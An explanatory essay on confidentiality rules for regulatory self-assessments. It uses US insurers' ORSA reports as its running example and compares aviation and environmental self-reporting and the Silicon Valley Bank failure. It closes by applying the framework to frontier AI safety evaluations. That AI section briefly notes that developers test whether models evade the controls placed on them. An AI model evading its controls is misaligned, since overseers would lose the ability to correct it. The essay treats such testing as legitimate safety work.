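# Confidential self-assessments: rules for sharing them with regulators and outside consultants, and their use for frontier AI safety evaluations

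## What confidential self-assessments are and why they need sharing rules

A confidential self-assessment is a firm's own written evaluation of its risks and how well it manages them, which it gives to a regulator on terms that restrict who else may see it. Large insurers in the United States have filed such documents since 2015, and developers of the most capable AI systems now write comparable ones about their models. The document is useful only if the firm is candid, but a competitor could copy the plans it discloses, and a plaintiff could quote the weaknesses it admits. The rules on who may hold, read and use the document therefore matter about as much as the rules on what goes into it.

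In a self-assessment a firm judges itself, whereas regulators' two older ways of learning about a firm, inspections and independent audits, rely on someone else to judge it. In an inspection, the regulator sends examiners. The template for US insurance inspections comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, which drafts model laws for state legislatures to enact. The NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* (2012) lets the commissioner who heads a state's insurance regulator examine a company at any time, and requires the commissioner to examine every licensed insurer at least once every five years. In an independent audit, an outside accountant checks statements that the firm has drawn up. A separate NAIC model regulation requires an annual audit of insurers' financial statements.

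A self-assessment is a poor check on a firm's honesty, but it can give regulators information that audited accounts lack. Those accounts show where a firm stood at year-end, but not what its managers expect to go wrong, how they rank those dangers, or what they would do if capital ran short. ORSA filings (the insurance version, described below) can hold forward-looking business plans and sensitive detail on how a company runs its internal processes, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs*. An examiner could find some of this in the files, but would have to know what to ask for.

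Standard ratios do not fill the gap either. US regulators use a formula called risk-based capital to spot weakly capitalised insurers. In comments printed with the papers for the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, pointed out that the formula gives no information about the range of scenarios that might hit a company.

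### ORSA, the running example

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. According to the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2026), the insurance group AIG got into severe trouble through AIG Financial Products, a London unit that was not an insurer. State regulators concluded that they needed a view of whole groups, and the NAIC introduced ORSA in November 2011 and adopted the model law on 12 September 2012. The law firm Foley & Lardner reported in *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012) that the NAIC expected the text to satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality and make US regulation equivalent to Solvency II, the European Union's regime.

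Under the NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), an insurer must maintain a framework for managing its risks. It must also conduct an ORSA at least once a year and whenever its risk profile changes significantly. The assessment covers the material and relevant risks of the insurer's current business plan and whether it has enough capital to support them.

The insurer files a shorter document, the ORSA Summary Report. A commissioner may request it no more than once a year, but the commissioner who leads supervision of an insurance group receives it without asking. The chief risk officer, or an executive in a similar post, signs it. The officer attests that the insurer applies the process described and that the board or a board committee has a copy, but nobody vouches for the report's conclusions.

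The NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025) divides the summary report into three sections:

1. The insurer describes its risk management: who answers for which risks, how much risk the firm will accept, and what limits follow from that.
2. It assesses its exposures, such as credit, market, liquidity, underwriting and operational risk, in normal and in stressed conditions. There is no standard set of stresses. The insurer picks its own, though the commissioner may comment on them.
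3. It compares the capital available across the group with the risks, and projects both over the business plan. An insurer that foresees a shortfall should describe what it has done or will do about it.

A plaintiff's lawyer would turn to that last passage first.

How much detail this requires is still in dispute. The NAIC surveyed insurers, trade associations and regulators in 2025 and published the replies in the papers of its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026). One respondent who reviews filings had seen risk descriptions ranging from just "interest rate risk" to full narratives. Another reported that some firms had cut significant material because they took the word "summary" literally. Insurers, however, complained that regulators were asking for detailed breakdowns that the firms did not use themselves, which one respondent saw as a drift away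 from the "Own" in ORSA's name.

Uniform tables would let a regulator compare firms, but a firm filling in the regulator's tables is no longer showing how its managers think. In a July 2026 letter included in the NAIC joint meeting papers, the American Council of Life Insurers made much the same objection to a proposal that insurers break down their capital by type of risk.

Whether an insurer must take part depends on annual premium, both from policies it writes directly and from risks it takes over from unaffiliated insurers. The total includes international business but excludes premium reinsured with the federal crop and flood programmes. Both the NAIC model act and the version Texas enacted, the Texas Legislature's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2015), set the thresholds at $500 million for an insurer and $1 billion for its group.

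| Insurer's premium | Group's premium | Summary report due |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 million | Under $1 billion | None |
| Under $500 million | $1 billion or more | One or more, together covering every insurer in the group |
| $500 million or more | Under $1 billion | One, on that insurer only |
| $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | One or more, covering the insurer, the group or both |

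A commissioner may still excuse a larger insurer because of unique circumstances, or require an ORSA from a smaller one that looks financially troubled. The NAIC estimates that insurers file about 300 reports a year, roughly 200 for groups and 100 for single companies.

### Who wants the document, and what for

The firm wants to satisfy its regulator without the document being shared any further. Legislators have largely accepted its reasons. The Iowa Legislature, in *Insurer Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2013), and the California Legislature both repeat the model act's finding that these reports contain trade secrets whose release could harm the insurer competitively. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies states in *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* that it does not oppose state enactment so long as, among other things, legislators keep all the confidentiality protections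 without significant deviation and let each company assess risk in its own way.

Insurance commissioners want detailed information in time to act. They use the summary report to decide how deeply to examine an insurer, and may call for the papers behind it. They also want to be free to rely on the report if they have to take action against the insurer.

Other regulators may also want the assessment, because a group may own insurers in a dozen states and several countries, and each supervisor would like the group-wide picture without commissioning it again. They may receive a regulator's analysis as well as the firm's own report, and the NAIC's *ORSA Information Sharing Best Practices* counts the department's analysis of a summary report as confidential information too. A leaked note in which a regulator doubts that an insurer has enough capital could do more damage than a leak of the insurer's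 own filing.

An outside consultant is a private expert whom the regulator hires to help analyse the data. The consultant needs enough material to do this, but may also have a commercial reason to keep what it has seen, because a collection of many insurers' risk models would be useful to its next client. The NAIC, which helps states with analysis, also holds insurers' data on a regulator's behalf.

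People suing the firm, such as policyholders with unpaid claims, investors or other insurers, want evidence of what its managers knew and when. A self-assessment is attractive to them because the firm wrote it before the dispute, for a reader it had reason not to mislead.

The public wants to know whether the insurer will be able to pay, but under the model act it never gets to read the report. The NAIC's data-security model law lets a commissioner disclose some information without the company's consent. The NAIC explains the difference by saying that a breach of personal data directly affects consumers, while ORSA involves no personal consumer information. The distinction is weak, because an insolvency also directly affects consumers.

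### Why a court may still obtain a confidential document

Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information except as permitted. Privilege is a legal right to keep information out of court proceedings even when it is relevant. It commonly protects a client's communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. People often confuse the two, which can have serious consequences because a judge can usually override a duty of confidentiality but usually not a valid privilege.

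Waiver is the loss of a privilege, often because the holder showed the material to an outsider. Workers' Comp Executive's *The Applied Underwriters' Legal Saga…* quotes a court in a dispute between California's insurance department and an insurer as saying that waiver occurs when the holder, "without coercion", discloses a significant part of the communication or consents to someone else disclosing it. Under that wording, a firm that files a lawyer's memo because a statute compels it to is arguably in a different position from one that volunteers it.

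The remaining terms concern ways to obtain a document. Anyone may ask a government agency for its records, and a public-records exemption allows or requires the agency to refuse. Discovery is the stage before trial when each side of a lawsuit can demand relevant material from the other. A subpoena is a legal command to produce documents or testify, and lawyers commonly use it to get evidence from people outside the lawsuit, such as a regulator.

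An invented insurer, Gulfside, states in its summary report that two severe hurricanes in one season would leave it $200 million short of the capital it needs, and that management has decided against buying more reinsurance. Two hurricanes hit, and Gulfside stops paying claims on time. A newspaper asks the commissioner for the report, and the commissioner refuses under the public-records exemption. A policyholder who is suing Gulfside subpoenas the commissioner for it, but the ORSA statute blocks the subpoena. The policyholder's lawyer then sends Gulfside a discovery request for the company's own copy.

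That request may well succeed. The NAIC acknowledges that the protections in its model laws, including the one for ORSA, do not exempt the information from a subpoena or discovery request made directly to the insurer. In federal court, Rule 26(b)(1) then lets a party obtain nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. The U.S. District Court in *Mahon v. Chicago Title Ins Co, et al* quoted this rule before ordering a title insurer to hand over documents. Confidential documents are not necessarily privileged, so Gulfside needs some other ground for refusing. It also cannot protect itself by keeping no papers, because the NAIC model act requires insurers to maintain the documentation behind the report.

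Judges take commercial secrecy seriously, but they often order the firm to produce a document anyway and limit who may read it. In a 2017 reinsurance dispute summarised by the law firm Carlton Fields, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered St. Paul Fire and Marine to produce unredacted papers that it called proprietary, because an existing discovery order protected them well enough. In another case, Travelers withheld reserve information as confidential, and District Judge Paul G. Rosenblatt read it and then granted the motion to compel its disclosure. Neither lawsuit was about a self-assessment, and a court might be more willing to protect an ORSA report, but a firm would be unwise to count on that.

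### Four questions for any regime

Gulfside's trouble came from a single copy kept in one place. Sharing creates more copies, and anyone designing sharing rules has to settle four things about them.

1. Who controls the data? A consultant that owns its copy can reuse it for another client. One that holds it at the regulator's direction cannot.
2. How long may each holder keep it? A capital forecast soon goes stale as a guide to solvency, but it can remain useful to a plaintiff for much longer.
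3. Who else receives it? Each new recipient may work under a different public-records law, with different security.
4. Can anyone use it in litigation? Getting hold of a document is one matter, and putting it before a judge or jury is another. The regulator's own use of it against the firm needs a separate answer.

The Texas Legislature answered all four questions for the copies that regulators and their consultants hold. The commissioner keeps ownership, consultants may not store the data permanently, and recipients must promise confidentiality in writing. Private litigants cannot use those copies, though the commissioner can.

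### The same problem in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it can do AI research with little supervision, and whether it evades the controls placed on it. Some of this work goes into internal-use assessments, which cover catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to the state. Outside consultants work for the regulator and see what it passes on, while outside evaluators examine the developer's models or practices under an agreement that gives the developer a say in what they see and may publish. Insurance regulators wrote the ORSA sharing rules with consultants in mind, so copying them word for word into an AI law would leave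 the copies held by evaluators unprotected.

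## Deciding whether to promise confidentiality

Legislators justified secrecy for ORSA reports mainly by pointing to trade secrets. Another justification, which applies to self-assessments in any industry, is that people write frankly only if outsiders cannot use the writing against them. If that is true, a promise of confidentiality gets a regulator information it would otherwise never see, but if it is false, the public loses access to a useful document for no benefit.

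### The candour calculation

Suppose a manager finds a weakness in the firm. Writing it down makes a repair more likely, since a board can hardly pay for a repair that nobody has described to it. Writing it down also creates evidence. The firm will record the weakness if

G > p × L

where G is what the firm gains from fixing the weakness, after paying for the repair, p is the probability that someone obtains the record and uses it against the firm, and L is the extra loss the firm then suffers because the record exists. If a plaintiff could prove the same thing from other evidence, L is close to zero. A record followed by a prompt repair may even help the firm in court.

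Suppose analysts at Gulfside, the invented insurer from earlier, notice that its storm model ignores flood damage along one stretch of coast. Fixing the model would cost $2 million and save an expected $6 million in losses, so G is $4 million. Gulfside's lawyers estimate a 10% chance that a plaintiff would obtain any memo the analysts wrote about the problem, which would add $60 million to the cost of settling. The memo's expected cost is therefore $6 million, which is more than G, so the analysts don't write it.

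Now the state passes a statute like the ORSA laws. It protects only the commissioner's copy, so the chance falls to 8% and the expected cost to $4.8 million. Gulfside still writes nothing. A privilege that covered the firm's copy as well might cut the chance to 2%, which allows for leaks and for judges who find exceptions. The expected cost would then be $1.2 million, and Gulfside would write the memo. Other gains from repair give other answers:

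| Gain from repair | No protection (record costs $6m) | Protection for the regulator's copy ($4.8m) | Protection for the firm's copy too ($1.2m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| $4 million | Silent | Silent | Records |
| $5 million | Silent | Records | Records |
| $9 million | Records | Records | Records |

Protection changes what a firm does only if the gain from repairing a weakness is between the expected cost of having a written record of it with protection and the expected cost without protection. If the gain is above that range, the firm writes the weakness down anyway, and if it is below, the repair is not worth making. The range is narrow when the law leaves the plaintiff's easiest route open. If a firm can make the repair on a spoken instruction, without a written record, protection makes no difference to safety, but the regulator never learns of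 the problem.

Companies have reason to fear being penalised for violations they disclose. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes well-publicised cases, the best known involving Coors in Colorado, in which companies found that practices they had thought harmless broke emission limits. The companies told the regulators, who might never have noticed, and received significant fines.

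Inspection adds a term to the formula. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, points out that in every economic model of environmental self-policing the firm weighs the cost of disclosing against the chance and the cost of getting caught. If q is the chance that an examiner finds the weakness anyway, and F the extra penalty for having kept quiet about it, the firm records the weakness when

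G + q × F > p × L

If Gulfside faces a 20% chance of discovery and an extra penalty of $15 million, silence costs it an expected $3 million. The left side then rises to $7 million, and Gulfside writes the memo even without protection. A regulator who wants candour can therefore hire examiners instead of promising secrecy, or do both.

The firm's gain is smaller than society's, because G excludes what policyholders would lose if Gulfside failed. A regulator may therefore be right to want a record that the firm has good reason not to make. How much a promise of secrecy helps depends on how many weaknesses fall inside the band, and the formula does not determine that number.

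### What the aviation programmes show

Aviation is the usual example of a promise of confidentiality that worked, and advocates of confidential patient-safety reporting in hospitals often cite it. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Someone who reports an inadvertent breach within ten days can usually avoid the penalty even if the FAA learns of the breach from another source.

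The Aviation Safety Action Program works inside a single airline. Employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. For most honest mistakes, the committee chooses a correction such as retraining instead of a punishment. The programme does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. Its protection is stronger against the FAA than against plaintiffs, because courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs may obtain the reports.

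In flight-data monitoring, an airline analyses recordings from its aircraft to find problems such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. The FAA agrees not to use data from an approved programme against the airline or its pilots, again with exceptions for crimes and deliberate acts. Candour matters much less here, because the recorder picks up a steep approach whether or not the pilot would have admitted it. Confidentiality affects only whether the airline collects the recordings and shares what it learns.

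The NASA system takes in tens of thousands of reports a year, so people will report on themselves under these terms. It is much harder to establish whether this makes flying safer. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes federal auditors who wrote in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure the overall effectiveness of the reporting programme, which the FAA had launched in 1975. Accident rates fell over those decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. We can't separate these causes by counting reports, and a rising count could even mean that more is going wrong.

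The programmes also promise different things. A pilot gets anonymity and relief from a personal penalty. An insurer cannot be anonymous to the commissioner who supervises it, and the ORSA laws leave the commissioner free to act on what the report contains. Aviation is good evidence that immunity combined with anonymity produces reports, but weaker evidence that secrecy alone does.

### What the environmental studies found

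American environmental law offers better measurements of the effects of such promises, because the states made different promises at the same time. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy. A firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it also meets several other conditions. It must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

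Many states went further than the EPA by giving self-audits a privilege, giving firms immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or both. On an August 2001 EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 25 states had a privilege, 21 had an immunity, and 20 had both. That overlap makes it hard to separate the two effects.

Four studies have tried to do this. Short and Toffel, in the working paper *Turning Themselves In*, examined which facilities disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. Stafford did the same for about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, of which only 325 disclosed anything in 2001. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, instead examined whether facilities owned by a sample of S&P 500 companies audited themselves at all. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tracked toxic pollution by industry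 and state from 1989 to 2003.

| Study | Outcome | Privilege | Immunity | Past inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Turning Themselves In* | Disclosure | No effect found | Some evidence of an increase | Increase |
| Stafford | Disclosure | No significant effect | Increase | Increase |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Self-auditing | No significant effect | No significant effect | Increase |
| Guerrero and Innes | Toxic pollution | Decrease | Decrease if limited, increase if sweeping | An outcome, not a cause |

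Privilege does badly in the first three rows. The disclosure result is not very surprising because, as Stafford explains, a privilege makes auditing less risky but gives a firm no direct reason to tell the regulator anything. Khanna and Widyawati's result is a bigger problem for supporters of secrecy, because an audit privilege is meant to get firms to look for their own problems. They also found worse compliance with the Clean Air Act in states with privilege laws.

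Guerrero and Innes reached the opposite conclusion. They conclude that privilege and modest immunity reduced pollution by encouraging audits, while sweeping immunity gave firms too little reason to avoid violations. They measured government inspections and pollution, which is the outcome that matters most to the public. But they did not measure audits, so they had to infer that audits were the reason pollution fell. Privilege also has two opposing effects in their model. More firms audit, but the regulator can no longer use the audit to judge how carefully a firm behaves, which gives the firm less reason to take care. Taken together, the two teams' studies leave the effect of privilege on compliance unsettled.

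Inspection has a more consistent record than immunity. In Stafford's full sample, the two had about the same effect. A typical facility had a 0.02% chance of disclosing in a year, and either a state immunity law or an inspection in the previous five years added roughly another 0.02 percentage points. Among the 35,000 or so facilities that generate the most hazardous waste, past inspections still predicted disclosure, but immunity no longer did so reliably. This does not show that immunity fails with large firms, because its estimated effect shrank only a little in the smaller sample while the uncertainty around it doubled. The estimated effect of going uninspected roughly doubled, which is the more reliable finding for regulators of big companies.

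Unlike the other studies, *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 whose violations came to light without it. This choice of comparison group may partly explain the different result, because all of its companies had already been found in violation, while the other studies include facilities that regulators had left alone.

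Firms mostly used the EPA's Audit Policy to disclose failures of reporting and record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA found through its normal enforcement. Such failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of the others. Before any discount, the EPA's fines for the disclosed violations would also have been lower, so these violations were probably minor as well as clerical. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 concerned the telephone company GTE, which had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

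A firm may have a tactical reason to disclose minor violations. Stafford found that a disclosure in 2001 cut a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. She warns that a firm could disclose a trivial violation to win an "enforcement holiday" and then commit worse violations during it.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 facilities that disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement, for a total sample of 19,986. Among facilities that had to report toxic releases, accidental and other one-off releases fell by 20% after disclosure relative to the matched facilities. The fall was 23% at facilities with clean records and 7% at those with recent violations, though the 7% could easily be chance. The study does not prove that disclosure caused the fall, because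 the disclosing facilities may have already decided to improve. Still, disclosure seems to be a useful sign of improvement at firms with good records, but not much of one at habitual offenders.

### The case against secrecy: Silicon Valley Bank

One drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot read the document. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, shows how serious that can be. According to the trade association CCUL, the bank had 31 unaddressed safety-and-soundness warnings from its supervisors when it failed, three times the average for comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's list of open findings includes weaknesses in how the bank managed its outside suppliers, developed its computer systems and monitored its exposure to countries under sanctions. Supervisors had also criticised its planning for a loss of funding and its modelling of interest-rate risk, the two problems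 that brought it down.

Investors and depositors could not see these findings, because US banking rules treat them as confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not publish even if it wants to. The bank's accounts showed that its bonds had lost a great deal of value, but not that its examiners thought it was managing the risk badly, or that it had not yet fixed what they had told it to fix.

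Critics usually complain that secrecy kept depositors from protecting themselves. A stronger complaint is that it took pressure off everyone who could have fixed the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors who identified vulnerabilities "did not take sufficient steps" to make the bank fix them quickly enough. It also blamed a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision. Outsiders could not ask why the findings were still open because they did not know the findings existed. In the candour calculation, secrecy lowers the cost of the record, but it can also lower G, because a firm repairs weaknesses partly so that investors and customers won't punish it. If G falls by more than the cost of the record, the firm becomes less likely to deal with the problem. That would fit the poor compliance that Khanna and Widyawati found in states with privilege laws.

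Defenders of bank secrecy reply that disclosure can itself cause a bank to fail. A bank pays depositors in the order they ask, and those with more than the insured amount can lose money if they ask late. They therefore have a reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news, even from a bank that would survive if everyone stayed. The run on Silicon Valley Bank followed its announcement on 8 March of a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. If supervisors had published their findings a week earlier, they might only have made the run start sooner.

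The reply is a good argument against publishing a long list of criticisms all at once about a bank that is already weak, but a much weaker one against publishing each finding when the supervisor makes it, while the bank still has time to respond and depositors have only one item to react to. It also depends on customers being able to leave overnight. Most car and home insurance customers have no balance to withdraw, although some life insurance customers can cash in their policies, and a software company's customers cannot start a bank run. Regulators outside banking should check that their industry has something that works like a deposit before using the argument.

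Confidentiality can be temporary or conditional. After the failure, the Federal Reserve published more than two dozen documents of confidential supervisory information about the bank, which helped historians and legislators but came too late to help depositors. State environmental laws take a more promising approach. Guerrero and Innes note that a firm typically loses its audit privilege if it does not diligently correct the violation. An insurance commissioner could similarly keep a weakness confidential while the insurer repairs it and publish it if the insurer misses a deadline. This would restore the insurer's reason to fix the problem without removing its reason to be frank. The threat of publication would be least credible for a fragile insurer, because a commissioner who feared causing a collapse would probably extend the deadline.

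### Voluntary and compulsory self-assessments

The environmental evidence comes from firms that assessed themselves voluntarily. Stafford explains that the Audit Policy excludes any violation that a firm discovers through a process required by law, a permit or a settlement. ORSA, by contrast, is compulsory for large insurers. Frontier AI has both compulsory and voluntary arrangements, since California requires summaries and developers agree to give outside evaluators access.

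A firm that must file a self-assessment still decides how much to say in it, as the insurer that wrote just "interest rate risk" did. The firm therefore still weighs whether to be candid, but for each passage instead of for the whole document. Pfaff and Sanchirico's warning also applies, because a firm that must list its weaknesses can fill the pages with small ones, and a commissioner who counts entries will learn very little.

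The results on inspection carry over best, because they depend on the firm's fear of discovery, whether or not it volunteered. An examiner who can call for the papers behind a report can find out what the report left out. Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations followed through on their commitments to regulate themselves more often under heavy surveillance, and that those with poor records followed through less. They also found more follow-through when organisations made their commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is a concern for compulsory regimes, since a legal duty to self-assess usually comes with such a threat.

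The improvement that Toffel and Short measured in 2008 does not carry over to a law that makes every large firm file. They treat disclosure as a signal, which can separate good firms from bad ones only if it is too hard for the bad ones to fake. When all large firms must file, filing does not help a regulator tell them apart. A regulator who rewarded it with fewer inspections would be cutting back on the one tool that most of the studies support.

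Immunity of the kind offered for environmental disclosures is only partly relevant to ORSA reports. An environmental disclosure admits a violation, so there is a penalty to waive. An ORSA report consists mostly of forecasts and judgements, and having too little capital for two hurricanes in one season is not in itself an offence. An insurer would instead want limits on how the commissioner could use the report against it.

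Legal compulsion is a reason to promise confidentiality even if the promise doesn't make firms more candid. A firm deciding whether to volunteer a document can weigh the risk and keep quiet, but an insurer under a legal duty has to create evidence that it would not otherwise have created. It is fair for the state to protect what it has forced the firm to write, at least from competitors and from plaintiffs who could not have obtained it otherwise. This does not justify withholding the report from the examiners, or keeping it secret after the firm has ignored its own warning.

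## Defining what is protected and how the regulator may use it

The NAIC traces the confidentiality section of the ORSA laws to a 1999 template that predates ORSA. More than a dozen NAIC model laws generally follow this template, with changes to suit the type of information and how regulators may share it. Insurers have asked for similar protection for other disclosures. In 2005, regulators were drafting a rule that would make each insurer describe any uncorrected material weakness in its internal controls. The health insurers' trade association wanted those descriptions kept secret, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AHIP Demands Protection of Audit Information* (2005). Doug Stolte, the Virginia regulator who chaired the working group, said he understood why companies worried about class-action lawyers using information meant for regulators.

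Vermont's *8 V.S.A. § 3588* and New Hampshire's *Section 401-C:8* follow the ORSA model act almost word for word, so the Vermont text is a fair guide to the model. A few states changed the wording, and their changes show which words matter.

### The Vermont text, clause by clause

The section covers "documents, materials, or other information", including the summary report, if the insurance department possesses or controls the material and someone obtained, created or disclosed it under the ORSA law. It does not protect a paper that exists only at the insurer's head office, because the department does not possess it, or a policyholder's complaint about a late payment, because the complaint did not reach the department under the ORSA law.

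Vermont recognises all the covered material as proprietary and as containing trade secrets. A firm that claims a trade secret usually has to show that the information is valuable because competitors lack it, and that the firm took steps to keep it secret. Vermont's recognition spares the insurer from having to show either, even for pages that would fail the test. Wisconsin's law omits this recognition but still makes the material confidential and privileged, so confidentiality does not depend on it. The recognition probably matters most when a copy reaches an agency whose public-records law exempts trade secrets but does not mention ORSA.

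The next clauses make the material "confidential by law and privileged" and exempt it from Vermont's Public Records Act. The exemption lets the commissioner refuse the newspaper's request in the Gulfside example.

Litigants also cannot subpoena the material, obtain it in discovery or put it in evidence. The bar on evidence covers copies that leak anyway. If a department employee leaked Gulfside's report to a newspaper, the policyholder's lawyer could read it there but, on the natural reading of the clause, could not show it to a jury.

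The bars on discovery and evidence apply only "in any private civil action", so they do not cover criminal prosecutions or suits by the state's attorney general. The bar on subpoenas has no such limit, so a prosecutor could apparently use the report at trial but not subpoena it from the department.

Early drafts of another NAIC model law, on market conduct (how insurers treat their customers), had nearly the same bars. Its drafters thought such absolute wording went too far, and ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Tweaks Market Conduct Model* (2004) describes how they added an exception for documents "as otherwise provided by law or otherwise publicly available". The ORSA text has no such exception. If Gulfside attaches its published accounts to its report, the department's copy is a privileged trade secret under the literal wording, even though anyone can read the same accounts elsewhere.

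The bar on testimony prevents the commissioner, and anyone who received the material under the commissioner's authority, from testifying about it in a private civil action. Without this clause, a plaintiff's lawyer could learn what the report contains by questioning the analyst who read it. Because these people may not be "permitted or required" to testify, a sympathetic examiner cannot volunteer either. The clause does not mention the insurer's own staff, so a court can still order Gulfside's chief risk officer to answer questions.

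As an exception to the litigation bars, the commissioner may use the material to further "any regulatory or legal action brought as a part of the Commissioner's official duties", but may not "otherwise" make it public without the insurer's prior written consent. The word "otherwise" implies that material may become public in the course of an action. Suppose the commissioner orders Gulfside to stop selling new policies and Gulfside challenges the order in court. The commissioner can show the judge the passage in which Gulfside admits that two hurricanes would leave it $200 million short, but cannot publish that passage simply to inform policyholders unless Gulfside consents.

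The consent rule also hinders conditional secrecy, in which a weakness stays confidential only while the insurer repairs it. If the insurer missed the repair deadline, a Vermont commissioner could not publish the weakness unless the insurer had agreed to this in writing beforehand. A legislature that wanted to threaten insurers with publication would have to change the rule.

Wisconsin's commissioner has a narrower power, to use the material in "regulation of the insurer or insurance holding company system". If Gulfside failed and the commissioner took it over and sued its former directors for mismanagement, Vermont's wording would fairly clearly cover the lawsuit, but in Wisconsin the directors could argue that suing them is not regulating the insurer.

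### Four items at the boundary

The filed report is clearly protected, since the Vermont text names it. The insurer's answers to follow-up questions are almost as clearly protected, because the model act refers to "additional requests for information" during the review, and any answer is information disclosed to the commissioner under the act. The words "other information" are broad enough to cover an answer given by telephone.

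A commissioner can also ask the same question in an ordinary examination. The NAIC holds that the examination law's protections would then apply as well. Wisconsin instead exempts ORSA reports and related information from its general confidentiality section, so only the ORSA chapter governs them. An insurer would be wise to ask which law a question falls under and note it on the answer.

Vermont protects the regulator's own analysis by covering material "created by" the regulator, as well as material "obtained by" or "disclosed to" it. Arkansas's wording is narrower. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the law recognises material that the commissioner creates as proprietary, but it makes privileged only what someone has "submitted" under the law, and it exempts from public-records requests only the information the law requires. An analyst's memo doubting Gulfside's capital is neither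 submitted nor required. A judge might well read the clauses together and protect the memo anyway, but the department's staff can't be sure of that when they write it.

Under Vermont's wording, the memo counts as protected material, so the commissioner needs Gulfside's consent even to publish the department's own opinion of Gulfside.

The underlying business records, which the insurer must keep, are the hardest item. Only the copy in the department's files is protected, not the insurer's original. The same is true of the full internal assessment, which the filed report only summarises. Gulfside's lawyers would certainly quote the model act's definition of it as "a confidential internal assessment", but that definition does not create a privilege.

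Gulfside might have a stronger argument based on the word "control". Many American courts hold that a person controls a document if they have a legal right to obtain it. The commissioner has a legal right to obtain all of Gulfside's supporting papers, so Gulfside could argue that the papers are protected even if it never hands them over. The NAIC disagrees, reading the protections as not covering a discovery request made directly to an insurer. A drafter who agrees with the NAIC should either write "possession" and omit "control", or state the limit explicitly.

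| Item | The commissioner's copy | The insurer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filed summary report | Protected | Not protected |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Protected if the commissioner asked under the ORSA law | Not protected |
| The commissioner's analysis | Protected in Vermont, doubtful in Arkansas | Probably not protected, if the commissioner sends one |
| Underlying business records | Protected | Not protected, unless a court accepts the argument about control |

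### Protecting a document without protecting its facts

A law can protect a statement in a filing without protecting the fact it describes. If Gulfside's filing says that its storm model ignores some flood damage, the policyholder's lawyer cannot obtain the commissioner's copy of that statement, but can still question Gulfside's head modeller under oath about whether the model includes flood damage, and can demand the model itself.

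If the law protected the facts as well, a firm could keep any embarrassing record out of court by filing it. Gulfside could attach ten years of internal emails to its report, and a policyholder with a good claim could no longer use them as evidence. In the candour calculation, protection is meant to remove L, the extra loss that a firm suffers because a record exists. Protecting the facts would also remove the liability that Gulfside would have faced if nobody had written anything. Gulfside would then have less reason to fix the model, because avoiding that liability is part of what it gains by doing so.

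The NAIC drew this distinction in its data-security model law, under which insurers report cyberattacks. In the NAIC's view, the fact that an attack occurred is not a trade secret, so the model law does not automatically treat the report as one. An insurer may still claim trade-secret protection under ordinary state law.

The ORSA text is less clear on this point. On its own, the phrase "other information" might suggest that a fact is protected everywhere once the insurer has reported it. Only the condition that the information be in the department's possession rules out that reading.

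### Hospitals and patient safety work product

Congress put the distinction into the definition in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and other care providers may send reports and analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, specialist bodies that the federal health secretary lists. The health department explained in the Federal Register that the system is voluntary (*Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, 2008).

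The Act protects "patient safety work product", defined in *§ 299b–21* of the U.S. Code. This includes reports, analyses and statements that could improve the safety or quality of care, if a provider assembles or develops them for a patient safety organisation and sends them to it. It also includes the organisation's own work. It excludes medical records, billing information and any other original record, along with anything the provider collects or keeps separately from the reporting system. Sending a copy of an excluded record to the organisation does not make the copy work product.

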